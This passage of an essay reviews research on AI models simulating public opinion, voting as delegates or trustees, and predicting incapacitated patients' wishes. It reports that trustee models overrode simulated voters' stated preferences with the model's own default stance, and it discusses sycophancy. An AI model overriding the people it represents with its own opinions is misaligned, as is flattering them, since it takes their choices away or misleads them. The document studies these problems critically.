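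Unlike the models, the participants spent days in discussion as well as reading the briefing. Meeting political opponents seems more likely to cause warmer feelings than reading a document about tax. If information alone changes opinions as little as James Fishkin and his colleagues say, a model that predicted almost no change might be right about people who had only read the briefing. But that doesn't fully justify DeepSeek V3's answers, 97 per cent of which moved by less than a point on these questions. Real people's answers are rarely that steady, even when nothing has happened between surveys.

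Adding replies from other simulated participants brought GPT-5.1 closer to the human result, at +0.17, but nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot. Letting Gemini reason first barely reduced the overshoot.

GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, where its answers moved in the opposite direction from people's on 12 of 47, compared with four of the five questions about "those people". But about 59 per cent of its individual policy answers moved by less than a point, compared with 33 per cent of people's, so it missed much of the movement within the group.

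### Is it "self-sycophancy"?

Wali and Tayyab suggest that the model defers to its own stereotype of the persona and neglects the briefing. They call this self-sycophancy, since a sycophantic model defers to its user in much the same way. Their best evidence is that each model's answers moved in opposite directions depending on which party the question named. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile to the other party and much less critical of their own, while Gemini's did the reverse.

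Stereotypes probably play a part, since party labels somewhat affected how far Gemini's answers moved even when the rest of the persona stayed the same. But under this theory, GPT-5.1 stereotypes partisans as disliking their opponents, while Gemini stereotypes them as favouring their own side. We can explain nearly any result if we may choose a stereotype for each model after seeing its results. The theory also doesn't easily explain why hostility under GPT-5.1 rose most among Independents, who have no opposing party.

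Another possible explanation is that the briefing made GPT-5.1 play a partisan more fully. Its personas started out milder than real people, averaging 4.75 on "don't know enough" where participants averaged 5.97. After the briefing, the model averaged 6.03 and participants averaged 5.96. On that item, GPT-5.1's final answer was almost exactly right even though it got the change badly wrong. Wali and Tayyab accept that their evidence can't separate self-sycophancy from associations the models learned in training, so "stereotyping" would be a safer name for the effect.

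### Starting from her real answer

A model that gets someone's initial view wrong has little chance of predicting their updated view. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, measured how much this matters. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on a topic and gave their view again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each person individually.

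When the models were given a person's real first answer, five of the six predicted the second without systematic bias, though their predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Leaving out the person's demographics and personality made no consistent difference when a model had the first answer. When the models had to predict the first answer from those details, all six got both answers wrong.

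The lack of a lean is a fairly weak success because people's views hardly moved on average. A rule that predicted no change for anyone might also have looked nearly unbiased. The models also couldn't predict which comments people found convincing. The correlation between a model's ranking of the three comments and the person's own was essentially zero (between −0.04 and 0.02). People disagreed about which comments were good, while each model gave much the same ranking whichever person it was simulating.

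So a model given the woman's opposition to the carbon tax has a reasonable chance of predicting her opinion after she reads a few comments, mostly because people's opinions tend not to change much. No one has shown that it can predict whether the refund or some other argument would shift her opinion. Pohl and colleagues add that errors may build up in simulations with many rounds, because each predicted opinion is used to make the next prediction.

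### A discussion with nobody else in it

Deliberation is supposed to work partly through what other people say. Jang and colleagues tested whether this happens among simulated people, using 640 Korean personas and the eight policy questions described earlier. The personas matched Koreans' views poorly from the start. Their answers differed from those of the groups they represented by an average of 29 points, and they got the direction of differences between groups right less than half the time.

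The researchers put the personas in rooms of six, usually with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every persona spoke once and then answered a private survey. Over the three rounds, 35 to 50 per cent of GPT-6-sol's personas changed sides. They responded to each other's points more as the debate went on, and by the end most had given reasons for both positions. Anyone reading the transcripts would probably have thought the discussion was working.

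Then the team reran the same rooms without discussion, so each persona saw only its own earlier turns. The final answers were nearly the same. On whether to put the environment before economic growth, an average of 5.7 of the six personas chose the environment, with or without a discussion. For five of the six models tested, the two versions differed by no more than half a persona per room, averaged across questions. Hearing the other personas did affect the answers in some rooms, especially on whether to protect the environment through stricter penalties or voluntary efforts, but most of the change in answers also occurred without discussion.

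A single line in the prompt had a much larger effect. When the first speaking turn included a reminder of which side the persona had chosen, the share of GPT-6-sol's personas that changed sides fell from 48 per cent to zero. Neither figure is much evidence about Koreans, because the researcher can change the result by including or leaving out that line.

The quality of the discussion in the transcripts doesn't reveal whether anyone changed sides. Two other models rated the transcripts on giving reasons, showing respect and responding to others, and rooms where nobody changed sides scored at least as well as rooms where some participants did.

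### The Shin-Kori reactors

Jang and colleagues also compared simulated deliberation with a real deliberative poll. In 2017 the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, stopped work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were 28.8 per cent complete, and asked a panel of citizens whether to finish them. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, 471 people spent 33 days on the question, with a 70-page sourcebook, 11 video lectures and a three-day meeting. At the end, 59.5 per cent wanted to resume construction, and Moon accepted the result.

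In the same panel, 53.2 per cent wanted less nuclear power in the long run and 35.5 per cent wanted to keep it. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, reads this as a practical compromise by people who cared most about safety but thought the country couldn't switch to other energy sources at once. A model given data only on whether people liked nuclear power could easily have missed this compromise.

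Among panel members who took a side, the share in favour of resuming hardly changed, from 57.0 per cent at the start to 59.2 at the end. But the undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8 per cent to 3.3, so support across the whole panel rose from about 37 to 57 per cent for resuming and from about 28 to 39 for halting. Much of the deliberation's effect was to give people an opinion. Isozaki notes that most of those who had been undecided ended up favouring resuming, and the head of the commission told Jung (2017) of the Korea Times that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their views.

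For the simulation, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real respondents' records in the first survey, giving each agent the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both cases and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming among those who took a side.

| | At the start | After reading | After discussion | After monologue instead |
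|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

Reading the summaries lowered support for resuming construction in five of the six models, while the panel's support rose slightly. After the discussion, all six models produced a majority for halting construction. A government that relied on any of them would have received the opposite recommendation to its citizens'. Yet when the researchers asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly named the side that had won in 2017.

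Where real groups differed by more than five points in the first survey, the models' agents put them in the correct order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. They did far better here than on the eight policy questions, perhaps because these personas included a political party.

Each summary was only about 340 Korean characters long, a poor substitute for a 70-page book and a month of lectures, so fuller materials might have brought the models closer. But it isn't clear that more reading would fix how the agents responded to each other. The team showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the source label. With GPT-6-sol, 93 per cent of agents switched sides when the label presented the argument as their own last turn, 75 per cent when it had no label, 34 per cent when it was attributed to an expert and 18 per cent when it was attributed to another participant. Telling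 the agents their respondent's real first answer brought the final totals closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents then took that side.

A model also can't rely on a general rule about which way deliberation moves people on a subject. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean poll with one the Japanese government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster. In Japan, support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. The Japanese were choosing a target for 2030, while the Koreans were deciding about two partly built reactors, so both publics may have judged sensibly.

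### Talking to real people

Hewitt and colleagues studied how conversations with a model affect people's real opinions, instead of predicting those opinions. They recruited 4,088 Americans and asked each for their views on proposals from one of 12 topics, before and after a chat with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The 65 proposals came from the four American deliberative polls in the last section and covered subjects such as tax, energy, voting and chatbots. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel.

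Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after the chats as it had in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for both the questions on American policy (p = 0.02) and those on chatbots (p = 0.01), though these p-values don't measure how strong it was. The association was absent among people who talked about travel, so discussing the topic seems to be responsible. The six models did not clearly differ.

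The chats did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The average gap between them grew by 0.03 points, which is effectively no change, whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. People's opinions also became slightly more spread out, although the increase wasn't clearly larger than in the control group.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose, for example, that half the public rates a carbon tax 8 out of 10 and the other half rates it 2.

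| | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| After a deliberative poll | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| After talking to a model | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The average rises by one point either way. In the deliberative poll, opponents learned about the refund. In the chats, the model told supporters that they were right. A benchmark that compared only the averages would score the two as identical. (The real results were milder than this, and the association with the polls held within parties too.)

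Comparing each group separately would catch this case but not every case. Two people can both move from 2 to 4, one because they learned about a real refund and the other because they believed a false claim that the tax would lower petrol prices. To tell them apart, a researcher has to read the conversations, check the claims and ask people for their reasons. Hewitt and colleagues say that similar shifts don't show a similar mechanism, and they advise against training models to raise the score. They suggest that sycophancy may explain why the party gap didn't shrink, but they didn't test this. Other possible explanations are that ten minutes was too short or that nobody in the conversation held the opposing view.

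A difference from the polls isn't always a fault. A model might mention something the briefing left out that gives people a good reason to move the other way.

### Predicting a change of mind and helping with one

Predicting the woman's first answer requires information about how people like her respond to surveys, and a pollster can check the prediction by phoning her. A prediction of her considered judgment also depends on what she hasn't heard, which arguments would convince her and who would deliberate with her. The only proper check is to hold the deliberation. Wali and Tayyab recommend running a small one first and using it to correct the model's predictions. That could work if the model's predicted shifts in opinion are reliably twice as large as people's actual shifts, since a researcher can halve them. It won't help much if the model predicts shifts in the right direction on some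 questions and the wrong direction on others.

A model can help the woman think about the tax without predicting what she will conclude, but it needs to get the facts right, include the ones that matter to her and present the case both for and against the tax. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates in a similar way, to bring up arguments for people to consider. They haven't tested how well this works, but the simulation wouldn't have to be as accurate as it would to predict people's conclusions. If a simulated participant points out that a yearly refund doesn't pay the January heating bill, she can judge that point for herself, whether or not any real low-income Korean or American would have raised it.

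Helping her deliberate has a risk that a private prediction doesn't, because it changes what she thinks. In a deliberative poll, a committee of rivals checks the briefing and other participants can argue with it. In a chat, one model chooses the facts and answers the objections. Switching to another model may not give her much of a second opinion, because the six models had such similar effects. She can still disagree. If she hears about the refund, considers the objections and still opposes the tax, a prediction of "support" would have been wrong, while a model that had only informed her would have nothing to correct.

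## What happens when a model decides on a person's behalf?

A model that votes on behalf of the woman in the carbon-tax case can't leave the conclusion to her. It can act as a delegate and oppose the tax because she would, or as a trustee and choose whatever it judges best for her, and researchers have tried both approaches.

### A stand-in that gets the same result

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a perfect delegate doesn't have to say exactly what the person would have said, because the choice of words may make no difference to the decision. It also argues that coming close to the person's words at each step of a discussion may not be enough. Each reply affects the next, so the delegate may still end up far from where the person would have.

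They define digital representation by its result instead. A model represents someone if the group's decision turns out as it would have if that person had taken part. The measure of failure is

shortfall = largest gap, over the decision procedures considered, between the expected payoffs with the person and with the stand-in

where a payoff is how much a participant values the outcome.

Suppose five people vote on the carbon tax and the majority wins. If the other four split evenly, the stand-in has to vote "no", as the woman would, to get the same result. If the other four all support the tax, her vote can't change the result, so a stand-in that ignores her and votes "yes" still passes the test. Taking the largest gap over many procedures is meant to catch this. Under a rule that requires unanimity, for instance, her "no" would have blocked the tax.

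To test the idea, Jarrett and colleagues used records of British groups of three to five people who had tried to agree on a statement about a political question. Each person wrote an opinion, a mediating model drafted a joint statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The team trained two language models on the critiques of 1,828 participants. The models then wrote critiques in place of 462 other people, on questions that weren't in the training data.

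Whether the trained stand-ins replaced one person or the whole group, the revised statement scored about as high for the participants as the one based on their own critiques. But the scores were another model's estimates of how much each participant would agree with the statement, and nobody asked the participants whether they agreed. The stand-ins also had a large advantage, because they had access to what the person had already written on the same question.

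Even so, a model standing in for someone could leave out the point that person cared about. One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model included this worry in its response. The smaller one only expressed agreement with the draft, writing that it captured "the nuances of the issue well".

When the team replaced a single person's critique, even the weakest stand-in made little difference to how similar the final statement was, apparently because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. As in the five-voter problem, a stand-in can look faithful because the procedure would have ignored the real person too. The experiment used only one procedure.

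Jarrett and colleagues want to use these models to simulate group decisions before trying them on people, and they don't propose the models as substitutes for human accountability. They also point out that the models learn to copy people, including their errors. The woman would argue against the tax without mentioning the refund, so her stand-in would have to do the same.

### Agents that deliberate while their users are away

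*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in real debates on their users' behalf. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of what it learns. At set intervals, it looks through the open debates and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a joint statement, and ranks other agents' statements. A voting rule then picks the winning statement. The user doesn't have to be present or even know the debate is happening. When the paper was written, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions.

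It is hard to check whether those opinions belong to the users, so Low and colleagues looked indirectly, by measuring how similar the opinions in a debate were to one another. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts and gives 1 when the summaries point in the same direction.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.745 | 766 |
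| From memory or otherwise, by an agent the user ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Almost all of those agents had a substantial memory of their user. The agents that users ran elsewhere presumably relied on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as alike, so the similarity probably isn't due to a quirk of one model.

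Longer profiles didn't help either. If anything, agents with longer profiles gave opinions slightly more similar to the others in the same debate (a correlation of 0.15).

This is probably because an agent fills the gaps in its memory with the model's default answers. Its memory might include the woman's low income and long drive to work, but not her views on governments using prices to change people's habits. The agent can still write a fluent paragraph against the carbon tax, but an agent for any other low-income commuter could write much the same one.

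Similarity is an imperfect sign of this, as Low and colleagues acknowledge. Some users may really agree with each other. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview about a topic probably have more distinctive views on it to begin with. The finding doesn't contradict the earlier result that two-hour interviews helped a model predict people's survey answers. That study compared the predictions with each person's own answers, which nobody has done for the Habermolt opinions.

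Users can correct their agents by editing the memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows them something their agent did that may have misrepresented them. But of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. It seems more likely that many of the other 83 never looked than that they were all satisfied.

Editing the memory also changes only the agent's future opinions, not its past ones, so the more debates an agent has joined, the more old mistakes its user has to find by hand. When a user changes an opinion, the site can't distinguish a correction to the agent from a change of mind.

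The winning statements raise a similar doubt. Two models judged the site's method against nine other ways of producing a joint statement in ten debates, and both found its statements the most representative. However, they also rated the statements as vague, at 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how readily someone could act on them. The models judged representativeness by how well a statement suited profiles and opinions that other models had written, and no users rated the statements.

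### From copying a vote to improving it

A model that decides for someone does least harm where that person would otherwise have no say. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) suggests introducing AI representatives first for people who own shares through mutual funds. Fund managers usually vote those shares, and few investors want to do the work of voting themselves. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, 2 per cent of those eligible signed up. An AI representative could learn an investor's views, vote accordingly, explain each vote and accept corrections.

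The proposal has a second stage, in which the representative would vote as the investor would after studying the question properly. At that point it stops being a simple delegate. The investor can check a copied vote against her own opinion, but she can't easily check a claim about what she would think after a month of reading. (The evidence in the last section suggests that models aren't good at this yet.)

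### The delegate–trustee experiment

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles directly. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters with varied backgrounds and write a short biography of each. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, all now old models, then each voted on behalf of every voter.

The votes covered 15 policies. Ten were on contested issues, such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. The other five were on issues where the team judged that experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Each policy came in two opposite wordings, so that a model couldn't do well by always saying "yes".

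As a delegate, a model read a person's biography and predicted how they would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how good the outcome would be for the person if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. To find each model's default stance, the team also asked it, without a biography, whether the policy would benefit society as a whole.

In the simpler of the two trustee formulas, the model gives a short-term and a long-term score for each option:

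total = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

where α is the weight on the short term. The trustee votes "yes" if that option has the higher total.

Suppose a model scores the carbon tax for our woman. "Yes" gets 30 in the short term, because her bills rise before the first refund arrives, and 80 in the long term. "No" gets 60 and 50. If α is the weight on the short term, the total for "yes" is 30α + 80(1 − α), or 80 − 50α, and the total for "no" is 60α + 50(1 − α), or 50 + 10α. Both totals are 55 at α = 0.5, so the trustee opposes the tax when α is higher and supports it when α is lower.

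The second formula uses scores for six periods of five years:

total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last five. Here α has the opposite meaning. A high α gives more weight to the future, and at α = 1 all 30 years count equally.

If "yes" scores 30 in the first period and 80 in the other five, and "no" scores 60 in the first and 50 in the others, the vote changes to "yes" when α exceeds about 0.51. With α at 0.4, the first formula produces a vote for the tax and the second a vote against it. Anyone who reuses the method has to reverse one of the scales before combining the results.

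In both formulas, somebody has to choose α. How much a person should give up now for a better life in 20 years depends partly on what she values, but nobody asks her.

### What the trustees did

Trustees that gave most weight to the long term agreed with the model's default stance on the contested issues more often than delegates did. The share of votes matching the default rose from 57 per cent for delegates to 72 per cent for these trustees with Claude Sonnet, from 65 to 78 with Claude Haiku, from 63 to 83 with GPT-4o and from 62 to 73 with GPT-4o mini. Support for more immigration, which all four models favoured by default, rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

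The effect was very uneven. The table shows how often the votes on contested issues matched the default.

| Voter profiles | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Republicans made up 36 of the 100 profiles, so a 43-point rise among them lifts the overall figure by about 15 points, roughly the whole average increase. The trustees also narrowed the voting gap between Democratic and Republican profiles from 73 points to 24, mostly by changing the Republican votes.

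On the five issues where experts largely agree, trustees mostly moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100, and the share of Republican profiles' votes that matched the experts' view rose from 68 per cent to 87. Only GPT-4o mini voted with the experts less often as a trustee.

Fulay and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off because a model acting as a trustee makes better decisions where experts agree but introduces its own bias where they don't.

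### Better judgment, or just the model's opinion?

The experiment can't establish the first half of that conclusion. On the consensus issues, the models' default stances already agreed with the experts in 39 of 40 cases. The exception was Claude Sonnet, which rejected a statement that genetically modified food should be allowed because it is safe. Trustees' votes on these issues should therefore move towards the experts whether the trustees reason well about people's welfare or fall back on the model's own opinion. Separating the two explanations would require testing trustees on issues where the default stance is wrong.

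The results for GPT-4o mini suggest a third explanation, that the trustee prompts made it lean towards "yes". As a trustee, it voted to raise tariffs on behalf of about 97 per cent of the profiles, but also to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. On the contested issues, its agreement with its default rose on all 11 statements where the default was "yes" and fell on 8 of the 9 where it was "no". Much of its apparent drift towards its own opinions may therefore be a tendency to agree with any statement it was given. This doesn't explain the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, which also moved towards their defaults on most of the "no" statements.

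The models' default positions are somewhat inconsistent. Claude Sonnet, for example, opposed raising the minimum wage, lowering it, and keeping it the same.

A trustee can also vote differently from a delegate because it considers different things. One profile, Margaret, is a staunch Republican in poor health who helps support her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it gave "yes" 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and "no" only 50 and 40. "Yes" scores higher at every value of α, so taking a longer view doesn't explain the change. The trustee considered what Margaret would receive rather than what she believes.

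If Margaret objects to the pension on principle, the trustee has served her narrow interest but overridden one of her aims. Giving more weight to the long term wouldn't fix this, and it wouldn't supply a missing fact either. The woman in the carbon-tax case needs to hear about a refund that arrives this year, and a trustee that looks 30 years ahead without knowing about the refund would still get her interest wrong.

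Agreement with experts is an awkward test for the same reason. Most economists think free trade makes a country richer, but a steelworker whose plant is about to close might well be better off with a tariff. A trustee that voted for the tariff on his behalf could be right about his interests, but the experiment would count the vote as a mistake.

Finally, GPT-4o invented the voters, so the delegates can't be checked against real votes or the trustees against real people's lives. The starting figure for Republicans may be low partly because models tend to exaggerate how closely people's opinions follow their ideology. If real Republicans agree with the models' defaults more than 19 per cent of the time, the trustees moved less far from Republicans' views than the table suggests.

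The result is still a warning, because the larger models tended to give their own answer when researchers told them to judge what was good for a person instead of predicting that person's vote.

### When the delegate flatters and the trustee overrides

Fulay and colleagues connect the delegate's weakness to sycophancy, which also puts a person's immediate wishes ahead of her longer-term interests. They didn't measure sycophancy, and a delegate need not be sycophantic. A model can tell the woman that the refund exceeds her extra costs, and then vote "no" for her if she still objects. It becomes sycophantic when it also defers to her opinions in giving advice. If she asks whether the tax will leave her poorer, and it answers "yes" because she believes it will, its answer matches her opinion but misleads her about her money.

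The weakness of a trustee model is paternalism. Edmund Burke at least had to face the voters he overruled. A trustee model may be able to write the good explanation that Hanna Pitkin thought people were owed, but evidence from Habermolt suggests that few people would read it and object. If the system treats silence as consent, it would count nearly everyone as consenting, including people who never opened the email.

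Trustees also make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 45 per cent of the public supports a proposal, and a widely used model votes for it on behalf of 92 per cent of its users, as the long-term trustees did for immigration. If those users resemble everyone else, the proposal wins once about 11 per cent of voters have handed over their vote:

0.89 × 45 + 0.11 × 92 ≈ 50.2

Accurate delegates would leave support at 45 per cent however many people used them. Fulay and colleagues warn that a general shift to trustees would give the companies providing the models a great deal of power. But delegates can cause a milder version of this problem, because agents that fill gaps in their memory from the same source will also lean the same way.

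There is still a good case for a model acting as a trustee. People leave many decisions to doctors, lawyers and pension managers, and would be worse off if those professionals only repeated their clients' first opinions. When the aim is clear and the person is missing a fact, as with the customer on the wrong energy tariff, a model has little reason to copy the mistake. The case is much weaker for a vote on abortion or immigration, where the person may know everything relevant and simply disagree with the model.

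People can accept a decision they didn't want if they think the process was fair, which may help when a model decides for them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people, some of whom explored a display of other people's predicted positions and recorded experiences. Participants who had given an interview could also see the model's prediction of their own position and dispute it. Everyone faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display found the process more legitimate.

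This gives only limited support to trustees. Participants had cast their own votes, and the decisions were presented as the result of a majority vote, so no model had overruled them. A pleasant process can also make people content with a decision that is bad for them.

Often a model doesn't have to choose between the roles. When the woman is available, it can tell her about the refund and ask. When she isn't, it can abstain if it doesn't know why she opposes the tax. The Habermolt agents, for example, are supposed to stay out of debates they know too little about. The models in the delegate–trustee experiment couldn't abstain, because they had to return a "yes" or a "no" for every voter.

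### What developers ask of their models

Neither of the two best-known sets of rules for how a model should treat its users makes it a pure delegate or a pure trustee. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its models, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to attend to a user's immediate request, the goals behind it and the standards the user would take for granted. The model should also respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life and give weight to their long-term flourishing.

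This last instruction is the closest to a trustee's role, but the document limits it. The model shouldn't assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If it disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can raise its concerns but should still respect the user's wishes. Askell and Carlsmith warn against flattery, moralising and paternalism.

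They use a version of reflective preference to judge whether someone's reliance on the model is healthy. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who wants working code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve may not be. By this test, the woman might endorse getting help with her consultation response every time, but she might feel differently if she found that she had stopped forming opinions about taxes because the model always supplied one.

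OpenAI puts more emphasis on instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains the reasoning behind the company's public rules for model behaviour. Models should follow a "chain of command", which sets whose instructions take priority among OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If models obeyed only the instructions that fitted OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

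This reasoning is close to the case against a trustee, but OpenAI also makes avoiding sycophancy a default rule. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults too, and only an explicit instruction can change them. The company also commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help the user.

In October, OpenAI rewrote its rules for models, organising them around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Models should use good judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to what people intend. One value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The rules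 also explain how models should use past conversations and stored memories to judge what someone prefers. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new one similar to the old in both philosophy and practice.

The companies differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic directly tells the model to weigh a user's long-term good, while OpenAI relies more on what people intend and on leaving them better able to decide. If the woman asks for help with her consultation response, it seems that under both sets of rules the model should mention the refund and then write the response she chooses. Both companies also say their models don't always behave as intended.

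The rules help less when the model itself has to vote. Askell and Carlsmith want the model, by default, not to share its opinions on hot-button political issues. This protects users from being steered in a conversation. But a model acting as a trustee can vote according to its default stance without stating an opinion, and the delegate–trustee experiment suggests that this tends to happen.

Asking the user also helps only if the user is the person whose interests are at stake. When a government department asks a model what low-income women think of the carbon tax, the department is the user. Under Anthropic's rules, the model should follow the department's instructions within limits and give some weight to other people's interests, including the women's. If the model isn't sure whether the women object to the cost or to the principle, it can ask the official using it, but the official doesn't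 know either.

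## How could one test whether a model serves a person's interests?

Doctors face a harder version of the official's problem when a patient is unconscious and can't explain anything. Medicine has long had standards for deciding in such cases, and researchers have measured how well people meet one of them.

### Deciding for a patient who can't

Substituted judgment requires whoever decides for a patient to choose what the patient would have chosen, while best interests requires them to choose whatever most promotes the patient's overall wellbeing. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* calls both standards widely recognised. According to the Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025), a living will comes first. Without one, relatives or legal representatives work out the patient's presumed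 wishes. If an emergency leaves no time for that, doctors act in the patient's best interests.

Substituted judgment requires more than repeating what someone once said, though it sounds like a delegate's job. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes it as a factual question about what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if they were able to, plus a moral claim that we should do what they would decide. A patient who could decide would normally hear the facts from a doctor first. So a model that copied the woman's "oppose" when she had never heard of the refund wouldn't meet this standard either.

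To test relatives, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a patient and ask what treatment they would want. Separately, they ask the surrogate, the person who would decide for the patient, to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them. (A few individual studies, which *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists, did find that hearing patients talk about their wishes helped.)

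As with digital twins, high accuracy can mean little if nearly everyone gives the same answer. A separate study of strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted the answer correctly 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of patients said yes and surrogates predicted yes for 97.5 per cent of them, so random pairing would have produced 95.1 per cent agreement. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

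kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The surrogates scored 0.18, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Only five patients would have refused the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them.

Surrogates also seem to have a default stance, shaped by what they would want for themselves. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old and said what the patient's surrogate should choose. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. These people were strangers to the patient, but *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that even real partners who meant to follow each other's wishes couldn't entirely put their own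 aside.

### Preference predictors

If relatives wrongly predict patients' treatment choices a third of the time, a computer might do better. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) applied the same rule to every patient. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. It was right 78.5 per cent of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4 per cent of the time on the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average.

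Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would use surveys of people similar to a patient to predict what the patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a working version, trained on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. It was up to 70.6 per cent accurate in predicting whether participants would want resuscitation, and more accurate than their partners.

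Critics objected that predicting a patient's preferences from those of similar people doesn't respect the patient's own reasons, even if the prediction is correct. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed training a language model on material by or about the individual patient. Two years later, the team had not finished a prototype. Their 2026 reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cites the simulations of 1,052 Americans as about 85 per cent accurate. That figure is a normalised score, so citing it this way makes the technology look more ready than it is.

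Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against using a model to infer a patient's wishes from their emails and posts. If those writings say what the patient would want, the family can read them directly and see whether a remark was a joke or ten years old. If the writings don't say, the model fills the gap with general patterns and presents the result in the patient's own style. Marchegiani would prefer software that finds the relevant passages and quotes them with their date and context.

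This argument is strong about what justifies a decision but weaker about accuracy, since many small clues could together predict a choice that no single email mentions. Whether language models can use such clues is uncertain. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), showing models 20 of a person's moral choices barely improved their predictions of that person's other choices. Those examples did contain useful information, because a small neural network trained on them reached 82 per cent accuracy in one version of the task and 76 per cent in another.

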